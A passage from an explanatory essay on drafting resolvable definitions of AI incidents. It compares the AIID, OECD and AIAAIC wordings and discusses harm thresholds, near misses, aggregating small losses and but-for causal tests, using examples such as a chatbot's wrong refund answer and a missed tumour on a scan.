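# Defining an AI Incident So That Others Can Apply the Definition, Including When the Harm Is Subtle

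## What makes a definition of an AI incident resolvable

An AI incident is, loosely, an event in which an artificial intelligence system helps cause harm, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist or a lawyer filing a brief full of cases that a chatbot made up. Three public collections track these events. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in November 2020, write up cases by hand from news stories, court papers and other public sources. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically gathers cases from world news. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is now an open public-interest resource, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC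 Repository*. People who write safety rules or forecasting questions have to decide what counts as an incident, whether they borrow a definition from one of these collections or write their own.

The cyclist is an easy case. Suppose instead that a woman asks a chatbot whether a train ticket is refundable. The chatbot wrongly tells her that it is, she buys the ticket, her plans change, and she loses $40.

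This is an AI incident under a literal reading of the OECD's definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classes financial harm as harm to property, includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, and sets no minimum loss. The case is less clear under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which treats a wrong answer that nobody relies on as a product error or, at most, an "issue". The woman did rely on this one, which brings it closer to an incident, but the guide also calls for harm beyond "ordinary inconvenience", and reasonable editors could disagree about whether losing $40 qualifies. AIAAIC's definition covers only an event that "becomes public", so the same loss may be an incident if she posts a screenshot and it spreads, but not if she only complains to her sister.

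### Three definitions and four terms

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the three wordings and finds that they differ mainly on whether harm must actually have happened.

| | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | An "alleged harm or near harm event", affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system "is implicated" | An event, circumstance or series of events in which developing, using or a fault in an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment | A "sudden known or unknown event" that reaches the public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and "causes or potentially causes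 harm" |
| Must harm have happened? | No, near harm is enough | Yes | No, potential harm is enough |
| The $40 ticket | Depends on whether the loss is more than ordinary friction | Incident | Incident only if it becomes public |

Terms for harm that almost happened are just as inconsistent. Suppose a bank clerk stops a man from sending money to a scammer who is using a clone of his daughter's voice. Most people would call that a near miss. AIID calls it a "near harm", and its editors record it as an incident because something outside the AI system prevented the loss. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as AI hazards, the OECD's term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. AIAAIC's phrase about potential harm seems to make the case an incident if it becomes public.

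AIID has a second category, the AI issue, for alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. For example, a paper describing a theoretical attack on a type of model is an issue. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* after a backlog of hard-to-classify reports had built up. At least nine concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. None of these reports documented a misidentification. The editors could wait for one, or they could say that the system's mere existence harmed Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The second option was open to the objection that human guards might have done the same harm without the system. Adding a category below "incident" let the editors keep the reports in the database without deciding whether the system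 had caused harm.

AIID's "issue" and the OECD's "hazard" cover different sets of cases. The bank clerk's case, for example, is an OECD hazard but an AIID incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) said in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that AIID would harmonise the two, but AIID's October 2026 guide still uses "issue". The word "incident" also has a different meaning in aviation, where it refers to a lesser event, such as a cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly, and "accident" is the word for serious damage or death.

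### Reliability and validity

A definition is resolvable if informed people with the same evidence agree, by a stated date, on whether an event counts as an incident. The evidence must be the same because people who have read different documents may disagree however the definition is worded. They need to agree by a stated date because an answer that takes ten years of litigation doesn't help someone who must act this year.

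A resolvable definition must meet two requirements that are in tension. It must be reliable, meaning that several people given the same file classify it the same way, and valid, meaning that the events it counts as incidents are the ones that matter for the purpose at hand.

A bright line, meaning a fixed number or a plain fact that anyone can check, makes judgments more reliable, but it can exclude serious harms and include minor ones. If a financial loss counts only when one person loses at least $1,000, judges with the receipts will hardly ever disagree. But if the chatbot gives its wrong answer about refunds to 100,000 travellers and each loses $40, their combined loss of $4 million doesn't count as an incident, while one man's loss of $1,000 does. A threshold of 10,000 affected users would exclude a single death and include an afternoon's chatbot outage, which Atherton and McGregor would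 exclude unless someone documented a consequential effect.

A definition can instead say what it means directly, for instance "harm that a reasonable person would take seriously", and accept more disagreement. How much more is partly measurable. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI events involving children, coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 before comparing notes. Their agreement was acceptable on the category of harm (0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but only moderate on worst-case flags (0.58). These coders were labelling events already in the study, so the figures are only indirect evidence of whether people agree on which events to include. The lower figure is still relevant because worst-case flags require a judgment about what might have happened, as does every definition that includes near misses or hazards.

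The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, refined its definitions, examples and questions over several rounds while classifying records from the AI Incident Database. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal backgrounds. Two careful definitions can also classify the same records differently. CSET's definition requires an entity that experienced a harm event or harm issue that someone can link directly to the behaviour of an AI system. According to the database's note beside CSET's charts, some of its incidents do not meet that definition.

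### What each user needs

Whether a definition is valid depends on what it is used for, so a wording that suits one user can be nearly useless to another.

An archive benefits from including doubtful cases, because readers can ignore them later, whereas evidence may be lost if editors reject them. This breadth makes the definition looser. The AI Incident Database's page *Defining an “AI Incident”* acknowledges this, contrasting aviation's clear definitions with the "adaptive" criteria and growing set of rules that AIID's editors apply. Atherton and McGregor describe those rules as defaults, which editors may set aside when applying them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair.

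A forecaster, by contrast, needs rules that stay fixed, because they have to say in advance how likely an event is and later need a clear yes or no. Changing rules are a problem here. The second version of AIID's guide is dated 1 October 2026, so a question written in September about the number of AIID incidents by the end of the year would have run under two versions of the rules. Forecasters will often accept a narrower and slightly artificial event if nobody can argue afterwards about whether it happened.

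When an event meets a regulator's definition, someone must file a report, open an investigation or warn another government. This is one reason AI laws tend to define narrower terms of their own. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which set numerical thresholds for computer incidents and also add together related incidents with the same root cause. A similar clause would cover the 100,000 tickets that the $1,000 threshold misses. The same paper reports that no earlier work had tested escalation criteria against real incidents, so it is unclear whether most such criteria identify the incidents their drafters intended. McGregor and colleagues add that if a law punishes failure to disclose, a lower tier that does not presume an incident has occurred gives companies a reason to disclose first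 and argue about the classification later.

Researchers need comparable incident counts, but they cannot take these directly from the collections. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled all three collections in *Whose Risks Count?* to study what companies tell investors about AI risks. Because the OECD's monitor includes hazards as well as incidents, they first had to screen its records for whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed. After merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents, 6,129 from the OECD's monitor and 2,872 from the other two collections combined.

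Even an unchanged definition can give different counts if the procedure for applying it changes. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models have sorted news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories since November 2024. They then classify the individual articles, and if these labels disagree with the event's label, the event gets the most common one. The OECD does not independently verify the stories. It has also been relabelling its older records by the new method, so a researcher who downloads the data twice may find different labels on the same past events.

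*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses a solution from epidemiology, where investigators agree on a standard definition of a case before they count any. Its template has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For the train ticket, the question would be something like "Among conversations with US users in which someone asks about refund terms, how many lead the user to lose money on a purchase, per calendar year?" The question is narrow, but two research teams could answer it and compare results.

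### AIID's five questions

The most developed working test comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), where Atherton and McGregor have editors ask five questions before creating an incident record. The ticket illustrates the difficulty.

1. Is there a specific event? A general risk or trend is not enough. The woman's purchase is specific.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? Nobody has to know which model it was, as long as a source shows that AI was involved. A screenshot of the chat would probably do.
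3. Did the AI system play a causal role? Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If the railway's own website carried the same error, the answer is less clear.
4. Is there harm, or credible near harm, to an identifiable party and beyond ordinary inconvenience? This is where $40 becomes awkward.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source must support the essentials, and the editor must be able to express any doubt without turning the record into speculation.

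The first two questions have nearly clear-cut answers. The fourth requires judgment, and the guide explains it with examples instead of a numerical threshold. A corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or a short-lived injury to someone's reputation may qualify, while a user's annoyance does not. The test is whether the consequence "matters beyond the bare fact of malfunction". Two conscientious editors could apply that phrase to the ticket and reach different conclusions.

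AIID also records publicly documented allegations of harm without adjudicating every factual claim. An editor need not establish that the chatbot cost the woman $40, only that a credible source alleges it. This makes the test much more reliable, since people can agree on what a source alleges even when they disagree about what happened. An entry therefore shows that a source alleged harm and that editors found the allegation adequate, but it does not establish that the harm occurred.

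### Five kinds of subtle harm

Harm is subtle when the event does not make clear whether harm occurred or what caused it. The five overlapping kinds of subtle harm make different parts of a definition hard to apply.

The threshold is hard to apply when the harm is small. The ticket is one example, and a machine translation service that introduces gender bias into sentences is another. Each user is barely harmed, but the service repeats the failure for a great many people. Perset and Aranda allow for smaller incidents to accumulate into a serious one, though they give no rule for adding them up.

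When harm is diffuse, it is hard to identify an event at all. In AIID's Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed election fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the election's legitimacy. No particular viewer was clearly worse off, and any damage was to public life. AIID accepted the case, but its current guide classifies aggregate studies as issues rather than incidents when they report a pattern without identifying individual cases, so Incident 348 might not qualify as an incident today.

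A definition that relies on a stated date can miss harm that is discovered late. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. A forecasting question with a twelve-month deadline could easily have closed before anyone knew there was something to report. The OECD's monitor has a similar but smaller problem. It adds articles to an event for four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

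Harm can also be intangible, with no observable injury or loss. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The OECD's definition counts psychological harm as harm to health, so the difficulty is finding evidence of whether the student suffered or was only at risk of suffering. Paeth and colleagues regard that uncertainty as inherent in recording intangible harm.

Severe harm can still be disputed. Mengesha and colleagues mention the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, and the lawsuits alleging that the products lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. The deaths are not in doubt, but their cause is disputed. If a definition requires proof of cause, people applying it may have to wait for a court ruling before they can count such a case, whereas a definition that accepts allegations lets them count it on the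 day the lawsuit is filed.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that incident databases built from news reports over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. A definition that counts only events reported in the press can be applied more reliably, but it has the same bias.

### The order of the choices

Once it is clear who will use the definition, the drafter has five choices to make, each of which depends on the ones before it. The first is the lowest harm that counts, because the drafter has to say which harms are in question before asking what caused them. The second is how much the chatbot's answer must have contributed to the harm, given that the woman might have bought the ticket anyway. The third is how to treat provoked cases, in which an attacker, a malicious user or a tester deliberately set the event in motion. For example, the woman might have coaxed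 the chatbot into promising a refund so that she could demand one. The fourth is who decides, on what evidence and by when, since even careful wording will leave some $40 cases undecided. The last is how to count incidents. The 100,000 travellers could be one incident, 100,000 incidents, or one incident with many of what AIID calls variants, meaning repeats that share its system, causes and type of harm.

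## Setting the lowest harm that counts

A harm threshold is the least harm that a definition counts. Without one, the $40 train ticket is an incident, and so is a chatbot error that costs somebody the price of a stamp. Drafters usually set the threshold with a number, a closed list of harm types, a visible consequence such as a refund or a sanction, or somebody's judgment. Many definitions combine these methods, and each method misses different harms.

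### A number

Under a numerical threshold, an event counts once its harm reaches a stated sum of money, number of injuries or number of people affected. Forecasting questions and some laws use such thresholds because people can apply clear cutoffs reliably.

Numerical thresholds work well for large, countable harms but badly for other harms. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* rejects economic impact as a separate criterion for alerting other governments, because a monetary threshold alone would exclude every non-financial harm. The paper also concedes that thresholds in general favour harms that are easy to quantify, such as deaths and property damage, over diffuse or cumulative ones.

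A fixed dollar threshold also ignores who suffers the loss. A $500 loss that one family barely notices can be a disaster for another. The same paper proposes "vulnerability modifiers", which would raise the severity of an event that affects vulnerable people, such as children or a chatbot user who already has psychosis. AI developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk, but nobody uses this information in severity ratings. A drafter could apply the idea by halving the dollar threshold when the victim is a minor, though this would give people one more fact to argue about.

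A company that keeps the incident records can often make an event fall below the threshold. It can report one faulty rollout as three regional problems, or refund customers before anyone adds up their losses. The definition should therefore state whether it measures losses before or after refunds. Measuring them before is safer, because otherwise a company can remove an event from the record by paying refunds.

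Where the threshold is set can matter more than how it is worded. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page reports how annotators from Georgetown's CSET rated about 100 early incidents on a scale described in words. They rated 46 as negligible ("minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied"), 19 as minor, and 18 as moderate or severe, and could not grade another 16. A definition that started at "minor" would have excluded nearly half of these incidents and left people arguing over the 16 ungraded ones.

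### A closed list of harm types

A closed list counts only the kinds of harm its writers expected, but it often sets no minimum amount, so it catches small harms of those kinds. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which applies CSET's harm framework to AIID, counts any physical injury, even scraped skin. It defines financial loss as being unable to keep, have or get something monetary, so the $40 ticket would qualify.

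A list of harms misses any kind that its drafter left off. It is easy to leave one off, as CSET did with psychological harm. CSET's first set of categories for AIID included it, and annotators found psychological harm in 18 of roughly 100 incidents, compared with 17 for physical harm. The second set left it out. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate the severity of AIID incidents, began with ten categories based on CSET's and then added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

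Harms left out of a rating scheme are also left out of research that relies on its ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical study of 1,498 incidents, uses severity ratings for ten types of harm, none of them psychological. If a chatbot badly frightened someone and nothing else happened, the incident could score zero on every type, unless a rater classed it as malicious content. In the study, a zero means that no severity was recorded.

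People can also game a list by relabelling. If the list includes financial loss but not loss of access, a company can describe a frozen bank account as loss of access, while a claimant can describe it as financial loss. Hoffmann and Frase point out that psychological harm can lead to medical treatment and so to financial loss. If two people are equally distressed, the harm might therefore count only for the one who paid a therapist. CSET's framework includes an "other" category for new harms. This makes the list more complete but no longer closed, so somebody has to judge what belongs in that category.

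### Tangible and intangible harm

CSET's framework divides all harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, is material, and a third party can see it happen, verify it afterwards and say with certainty whether it occurred. Intangible harm generally can't be observed directly. Hoffmann and Frase's example is a child who comes across a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker could see the video and the child's tears, but the video could harm the child even if the child didn't cry or no one was watching.

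The split between tangible and intangible harm is for consistency. CSET's annotators agreed most often about deaths and less often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to show the match. Some people would say the fans were disappointed, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Because people disagree less about tangible harm, data on it are less noisy and easier to combine across organisations.

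In the AIID version of the framework, CSET also asks for different evidence for tangible and intangible harm. A tangible harm must affect a specific and potentially identifiable victim. For an intangible harm, annotators need only be able to characterise the group affected. One such group is people with names common among Black Americans, because Google searches for those names brought up more advertisements for criminal-record checks. Annotators separate actual from potential harm only for tangible harm, since news reports rarely give enough detail to do so for intangible harm.

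A definition that counts only tangible harm leaves bias, psychological harm and loss of privacy out of the record. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it would count the families' debts but not the model's use of a second nationality as a risk factor. If officials had cleared every family before stopping any payments, nothing would have counted, even though the model had singled out immigrants for suspicion.

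The objection is stronger against some uses of the framework than others. CSET records intangible harms separately and does not discard them. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 37 of the 43 incidents involving differential treatment by race meet CSET's definition of AI harm, as do 18 of the 21 involving differential treatment by sex. But the AIID version has no category for privacy or psychological harm, although Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that both are relevant. They chose harmful content, differential treatment and rights violations instead, partly because annotators could assess these with reasonable certainty.

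Part of this loss is avoidable. A drafter can make privacy harm less intangible by counting the disclosure itself rather than how exposed someone felt, since who received whose medical records is usually a matter of fact. Psychological harm is harder to define by such facts. Counting only cases with a clinician's record would make judgments more consistent, but it would exclude people who never saw a clinician.

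### A visible consequence

Another approach is to count an event once someone reacts to it by issuing a correction, paying a refund, filing a complaint or imposing a sanction. These reactions usually leave a dated document, so people can agree on whether they happened. They also reveal harms that a drafter would not have thought to list.

In their guide for AIID editors, Atherton and McGregor separate such reactions from the harm itself. They class refunds, apologies, investigations and fines as "incident responses", which editors attach to an existing incident. A response can be good evidence of harm, but a definition that requires one will miss harm that got no response.

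*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm that set the hours of home care for people with disabilities in an Arkansas healthcare programme. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, producing wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the agency nor the software vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm. This case would have counted as an incident fairly early under a definition that required a complaint, but only after the lawsuit under one that required a correction, and perhaps never if nobody had sued.

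Some people also can't easily complain. Every case in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of AI events involving children, came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account.

This kind of threshold also rewards bad behaviour. A company can avoid creating an incident by ignoring its customers instead of apologising and paying refunds, or by calling the refunds "goodwill credits". People can also inflate the number of complaints. Hoffmann describes trolls on TikTok who reported posts by minority influencers in bulk, knowing that enough reports could trigger automatic removal even if a post broke no rule. People could use the same tactic to reach a threshold of 1,000 complaints. It is better to count a refund or sanction as evidence of harm without treating its absence as evidence that no harm occurred.

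### A judgment about ordinary friction

AIID's fourth question is whether the harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience or "ordinary friction". Editors decide where that threshold lies, and the October 2026 guide shows how they should apply it to several recurring cases.

Suppose a chatbot drafts a brief for a lawyer and invents a precedent. If the lawyer notices before filing, Atherton and McGregor would normally call this a product error or an issue. If the brief reaches the court, the error can be an incident even if the lawyer later corrects it, because it has affected a legal proceeding, and the judge and the other side may have spent time on a case that doesn't exist.

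For the same reason, a false answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify. Under the guide, editors reviewing chatbot cases should look for signs such as reliance on the answer, disclosure of private information, an unauthorised action, psychological injury or a serious procedural burden. An offensive or false reply without any such sign is not enough.

Outages are the hardest case to reconcile with the others. An unjustified account suspension may qualify as an incident, but an outage, which also leaves people unable to use a service, qualifies only if someone documents a consequential effect, such as interrupted emergency care, loss of critical access or material financial loss. Thousands of user reports are not enough, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to "use scale as a substitute for harm". One possible justification for treating the two differently is that a suspension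 is a decision about a particular person, often with an implied accusation, while an outage is a breakdown that affects everyone alike. But a freelancer who needs the account to work may lose the same day's pay either way. If she can document that she lost a $600 contract, the outage has a decent claim to be an incident, and that claim is no stronger if 10,000 people post that the site is down.

People using judgment can count harms that no drafter foresaw, but they tend to miss harms they regard as a normal part of life. The guide warns editors about several such biases, including applying one country's assumptions about privacy or dignity everywhere. A judgment is harder to game in advance than a number because companies have no figure to stay under, but it is easier to influence afterwards through the choice of words. For example, a company will call a wrongful suspension an inconvenience,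 while the customer's lawyer will call it a denial of access to her livelihood. Examples of what does and doesn't count, such as the two versions of the legal brief, limit how much these descriptions can change the result.

### Harm that almost happened

A definition that includes near misses needs a second threshold, for how close the harm must have come. AIID requires that the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and that something independent of the system prevented that harm. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which counts as near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The bank clerk who stops a payment to a voice-clone scammer is independent of the cloning software, so that case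 qualifies if a source documents both the scam and the clerk's intervention.

CSET's rule is slightly different. Hoffmann and Frase call an event a near miss if harm would have occurred but for randomness, luck or an "atypical intervention". For example, if a self-driving car fails to detect a red light, the event is a near miss if a pedestrian jumps out of the way, but only an issue if the junction is empty. News reports often lack the detail needed to make such fine distinctions. For 44 of the roughly 100 incidents in CSET's first set, annotators could not tell whether the event had caused harm or was a near miss.

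A successful safeguard is not an obvious reason to leave an event out of the record. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation counts a cockpit fire even when the crew puts it out quickly, because the fire substantially increased the risk of an accident. The robot that shuts itself down may have the same faulty motor control as the one the worker stopped, and an engineer would want to know about both.

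Two good arguments support AIID's rule. First, safeguards operate all the time, so a database that recorded every automatic shutdown or blocked request would fill up with events in which nobody was in much danger. Second, it would make careful companies look worse, because a robot with a sensitive cut-off would generate more incidents than a robot that had no cut-off but had not yet injured anyone.

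How much information the rule leaves out depends on who uses it. An archive built from news reports misses little, since a shutdown inside a factory rarely makes the news. A regulator could miss a great deal. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* found that developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it causes harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. Aviation, industrial safety and banking have precedents for tracking near misses, but as of April 2026 no binding AI framework required anyone to report them.

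The word "independent" is also unclear, because Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows. Under that definition, the worker who cuts the power might be part of the system, particularly if her job is to watch the robot. A company could exploit this by naming her the "human safety layer" in its manual, so that her quick reaction would count as a safeguard working as designed.

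A real case shows how much can turn on this. According to the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), a humanoid robot under test in China began moving violently near an engineer and knocked over the computer controlling it. It stopped only after a complete power shutdown. Under AIID's rule, the danger to the engineer was near harm if a bystander cut the power, but probably not if an automatic cut-off did. The OECD's monitor labelled the event an incident because it had endangered workers, although the OECD's own definition would make danger without injury a hazard. (The toppled computer might count as property damage, but that was not the reason given.)

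A definition could keep the useful cases without recording every shutdown by counting a built-in safeguard's success as an incident only when that safeguard was the last barrier before serious harm. It should also list which people and devices belong to the system. A robot that stops itself an inch from someone's head would then count, but one that stops in an empty, locked cage would not.

### Tiny losses to many people

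Suppose an AI pricing system at a supermarket chain overcharges 200,000 customers by $0.40 each. Together they lose $80,000. Hardly any of them will notice, and each loss is below any per-person threshold that a drafter is likely to choose.

AIID's warning about scale may not exclude this case, because the overcharge differs from an outage. Thousands of failed page loads don't add up to a new kind of harm, but 200,000 overcharges transfer $80,000 from customers to the chain. Atherton and McGregor advise editors assessing recurring pricing claims to look for a bounded deployment and traceable transactions, and the supermarket's records would show both. Editors would still have to decide whether $0.40 is more than ordinary friction.

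A threshold on total harm captures small losses spread across many people, but it can also count trivial ones. If a payment app with a billion users makes a rounding error that costs each of them a tenth of a cent, the total is $1 million. Almost any defect in a product that large would meet the threshold, so whether a defect counts would depend mostly on how many customers a company has. A combined threshold can deal with both cases by counting either a large loss to one person or a large total, and leaving losses too small to matter out of the total. The figures below are only illustrations.

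| Event | Per person: someone loses at least $500 | Total: losses reach $50,000 | Combined: either test, ignoring individual losses under $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 customers lose $0.40 each | No | Yes ($80,000) | Yes |
| One customer loses $1,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| One billion users lose $0.001 each | No | Yes ($1 million) | No |
| 100 travellers lose $40 each | No | No ($4,000) | No |

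The combined threshold gives the most sensible results here, but it requires three numbers, and the drafter has to justify each one. A dishonest company can also see from the $0.10 floor exactly how much it can take from each customer. The drafter could remove the floor for deliberate overcharging, but applying that exception would require evidence of intent.

Any total also depends on which losses are counted together. If the chain has 400 shops and reports each one separately, the $80,000 becomes 400 events of $200. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* recommends grouping events that share a root cause and fall within a set time window. The shared cause can be technical, such as the same model or dataset, but it can also be a similar behaviour in different models, or a common setting or adversary. For financial losses, a technical cause is the easiest to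 apply, for example by adding together all losses from the same pricing model over twelve months. The broader kinds of cause capture more losses but are easier to dispute.

A loss that seems to be spread thinly across many people may also fall heavily on a few. Hoffmann discusses accusations that online marketplaces, including Coupang and Amazon India, rigged their search rankings to favour their own products. A shopper who sees a slightly worse kettle first loses very little, but a rival seller whose kettles drop to the fourth page may lose their business. A per-person threshold might exclude the shoppers' losses and still count the event because of the seller's.

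A threshold based on total harm works for money, because dollars add up, but not for distress, because nobody can say how many slightly lonelier people equal one breakdown. *Designing escalation criteria* examined OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The paper judged that this warranted international escalation, even though no single event had triggered it. For conditions like these, it suggests monitoring the rate and reporting a spike above the usual level or a sustained rise. This requires continuous data, most of which developers hold. It also requires an agreed baseline, because otherwise each developer in effect chooses its own.

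Existing severity ratings can't fill the gap. MIT rates incidents one at a time and states that its scale does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events. Its lowest level, "negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question, so a researcher can't use the ratings to total the slight psychological harms. A drafter who may want that total later should record "slight" and "none" as separate answers from the start.

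## Deciding whether the AI system caused the harm

Suppose an AI system reads a chest scan and reports that it is clear. A doctor looks at the scan, agrees and sends the patient home. Eight months later another hospital finds a tumour that was visible on the original scan and has since spread. The harm is far above any sensible threshold for severity, so whether this is an AI incident depends on how much the definition requires the AI system to have contributed to the harm.

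### Five causal wordings

AIID uses the loosest of the common wordings, that an AI system "is implicated" in the harm. Atherton and McGregor explain that the system must have played an important role but need not be the sole or dominant cause. The OECD and the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, both use the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to". AIID's third question to editors is a but-for test of whether the harm would probably have happened without the system. Forecasting questions can be stricter. *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, on the prediction market site Manifold, requires AI to be "a primary cause". For *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, also on Manifold, the question's author defended the standard "directly and unambiguously".

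The result for the scan depends on what the doctor would have seen on her own.

| Wording | She would have spotted the tumour without the AI | She would have missed it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| "Implicated" | Incident | Incident on a literal reading, but not under AIID's own test |
| "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Incident | Doubtful |
| But-for | Incident | Not an incident |
| "A primary cause" | Depends on how people divide the blame between her and the system | Not an incident |
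| "Directly and unambiguously" | Incident if an official inquiry confirms the AI's role | Possibly an incident, on the same condition |

The looser wordings differ less than they seem to, because people who apply them tend to use the but-for test. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a practical but-for question is usually enough to decide whether a system is implicated. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains "directly or indirectly" similarly, and its examples include a doctor who relies on a wrong AI analysis of a medical image.

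"Directly and unambiguously" is mostly a standard of evidence, although it sounds like the strictest causal standard. The Manifold author meant that he would not resolve the question on speculation or rumour. He chose not to require that an incident could not have happened without AI, since this "would require unreasonable amounts of speculation", and accepted official confirmation that AI was directly involved. An inquiry could confirm that the system misread the scan and that the doctor relied on it, without asking what she would have seen alone. The case might then meet his standard but fail a but-for test. It is better to state the causal and evidential requirements separately, for example that the AI's error was a but-for cause and that an official report or court record supports this.

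### Where the but-for test is unclear

The test requires imagining the same events without the AI system, and people may imagine different alternatives. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, calls the choice of comparison the first difficulty in assessing a causal effect. Suppose the hospital bought the system because it had no radiologist. Without the system, nobody would have examined the scan closely and the tumour would still have been missed, so by that comparison the system didn't cause the harm, though it did when compared with a system that read the scan correctly. AIID's guide allows both comparisons, since editors may ask what would have happened without the system or without its output. The European Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred without the "incident or malfunction", which suggests a comparison with a working system. That comparison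 suits a definition meant to find errors. If the purpose is to learn whether introducing AI made patients worse off, the comparison should be with whatever the hospital would otherwise have done.

The test also fails when either of two causes was enough to produce the harm. Suppose a laboratory also mixed up the patient's blood samples, and doctors would have sent him home because of the false result, whatever the scan showed. Removing just one of the errors would not have prevented the harm, so neither is a but-for cause. Höfler describes a finer model, by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, that treats a cause as a combination of factors that are sufficient together, but not if any one is missing. A drafter could adapt it by counting an AI error as a cause if it was a necessary part of any complete combination. Both errors would then count, which seems right, but people would have to agree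 on which combinations were complete. For most definitions it is simpler to keep the but-for test and add that an AI error still counts when another cause would have been enough on its own.

Cases with a human reviewer are more often disputed in practice. The but-for test counts both the AI's error and the doctor's failure to catch it as causes, without ranking them, but some people feel that her approval makes the mistake hers. In a comment under Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, one person hesitated to attribute a software bug fully to AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code. That is fair when the programmer rewrote half of it. As a general rule, it would exclude most AI errors in medicine, law and banking, where somebody nearly always signs off on the output, sometimes after a few seconds. The European Commission's draft excludes harm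 due to users' "unexpected errors" but includes harm that results when a doctor follows an AI's wrong reading, so ordinary reliance on the AI evidently does not count as an unexpected error. A workable rule is that the AI still counts as a cause if the reviewer saw its output and accepted it without substantial change.

An omission should count only if the system was supposed to do what it failed to do. In the case of the misread scan, the system failed to flag a tumour, and Atherton and McGregor count failed detections. But the hospital's AI scheduling assistant failed to flag the tumour too. The European Commission describes a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation, which excludes the scheduling assistant because it was not meant to detect tumours.

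This works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has written down everything it is for. It can be unclear, for example, whether it is supposed to notice that a user is suicidal. Mengesha and colleagues address this by including omissions in their monitoring question, which covers conversations in which a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI system encourages them or fails to discourage them.

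### Why subtle harm defeats case-by-case tests

Investigators can estimate the answer for the scan by showing it to 20 radiologists without the AI's report, mixed in with other scans, and counting how many spot the tumour. They can't run a similar test for a man who became depressed during a year of talking to a chatbot.

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, separates general causation, whether something can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused the disease in a particular person. Epidemiology is mainly used to study general causation. When the harm is subtle, researchers can use it to establish that an AI system hurts people without identifying any of those people.

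Here is an example with invented numbers. A million people use a companion chatbot, and 120 of them die by suicide within a year. Among a million similar people who don't use it, 100 do. The relative risk (RR), which is the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users, is 1.2. If the chatbot explains the whole difference, it caused about 20 of the 120 deaths. The probability that it caused any one of them, picked at random, is the probability of causation:

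(RR − 1) / RR = 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 17%

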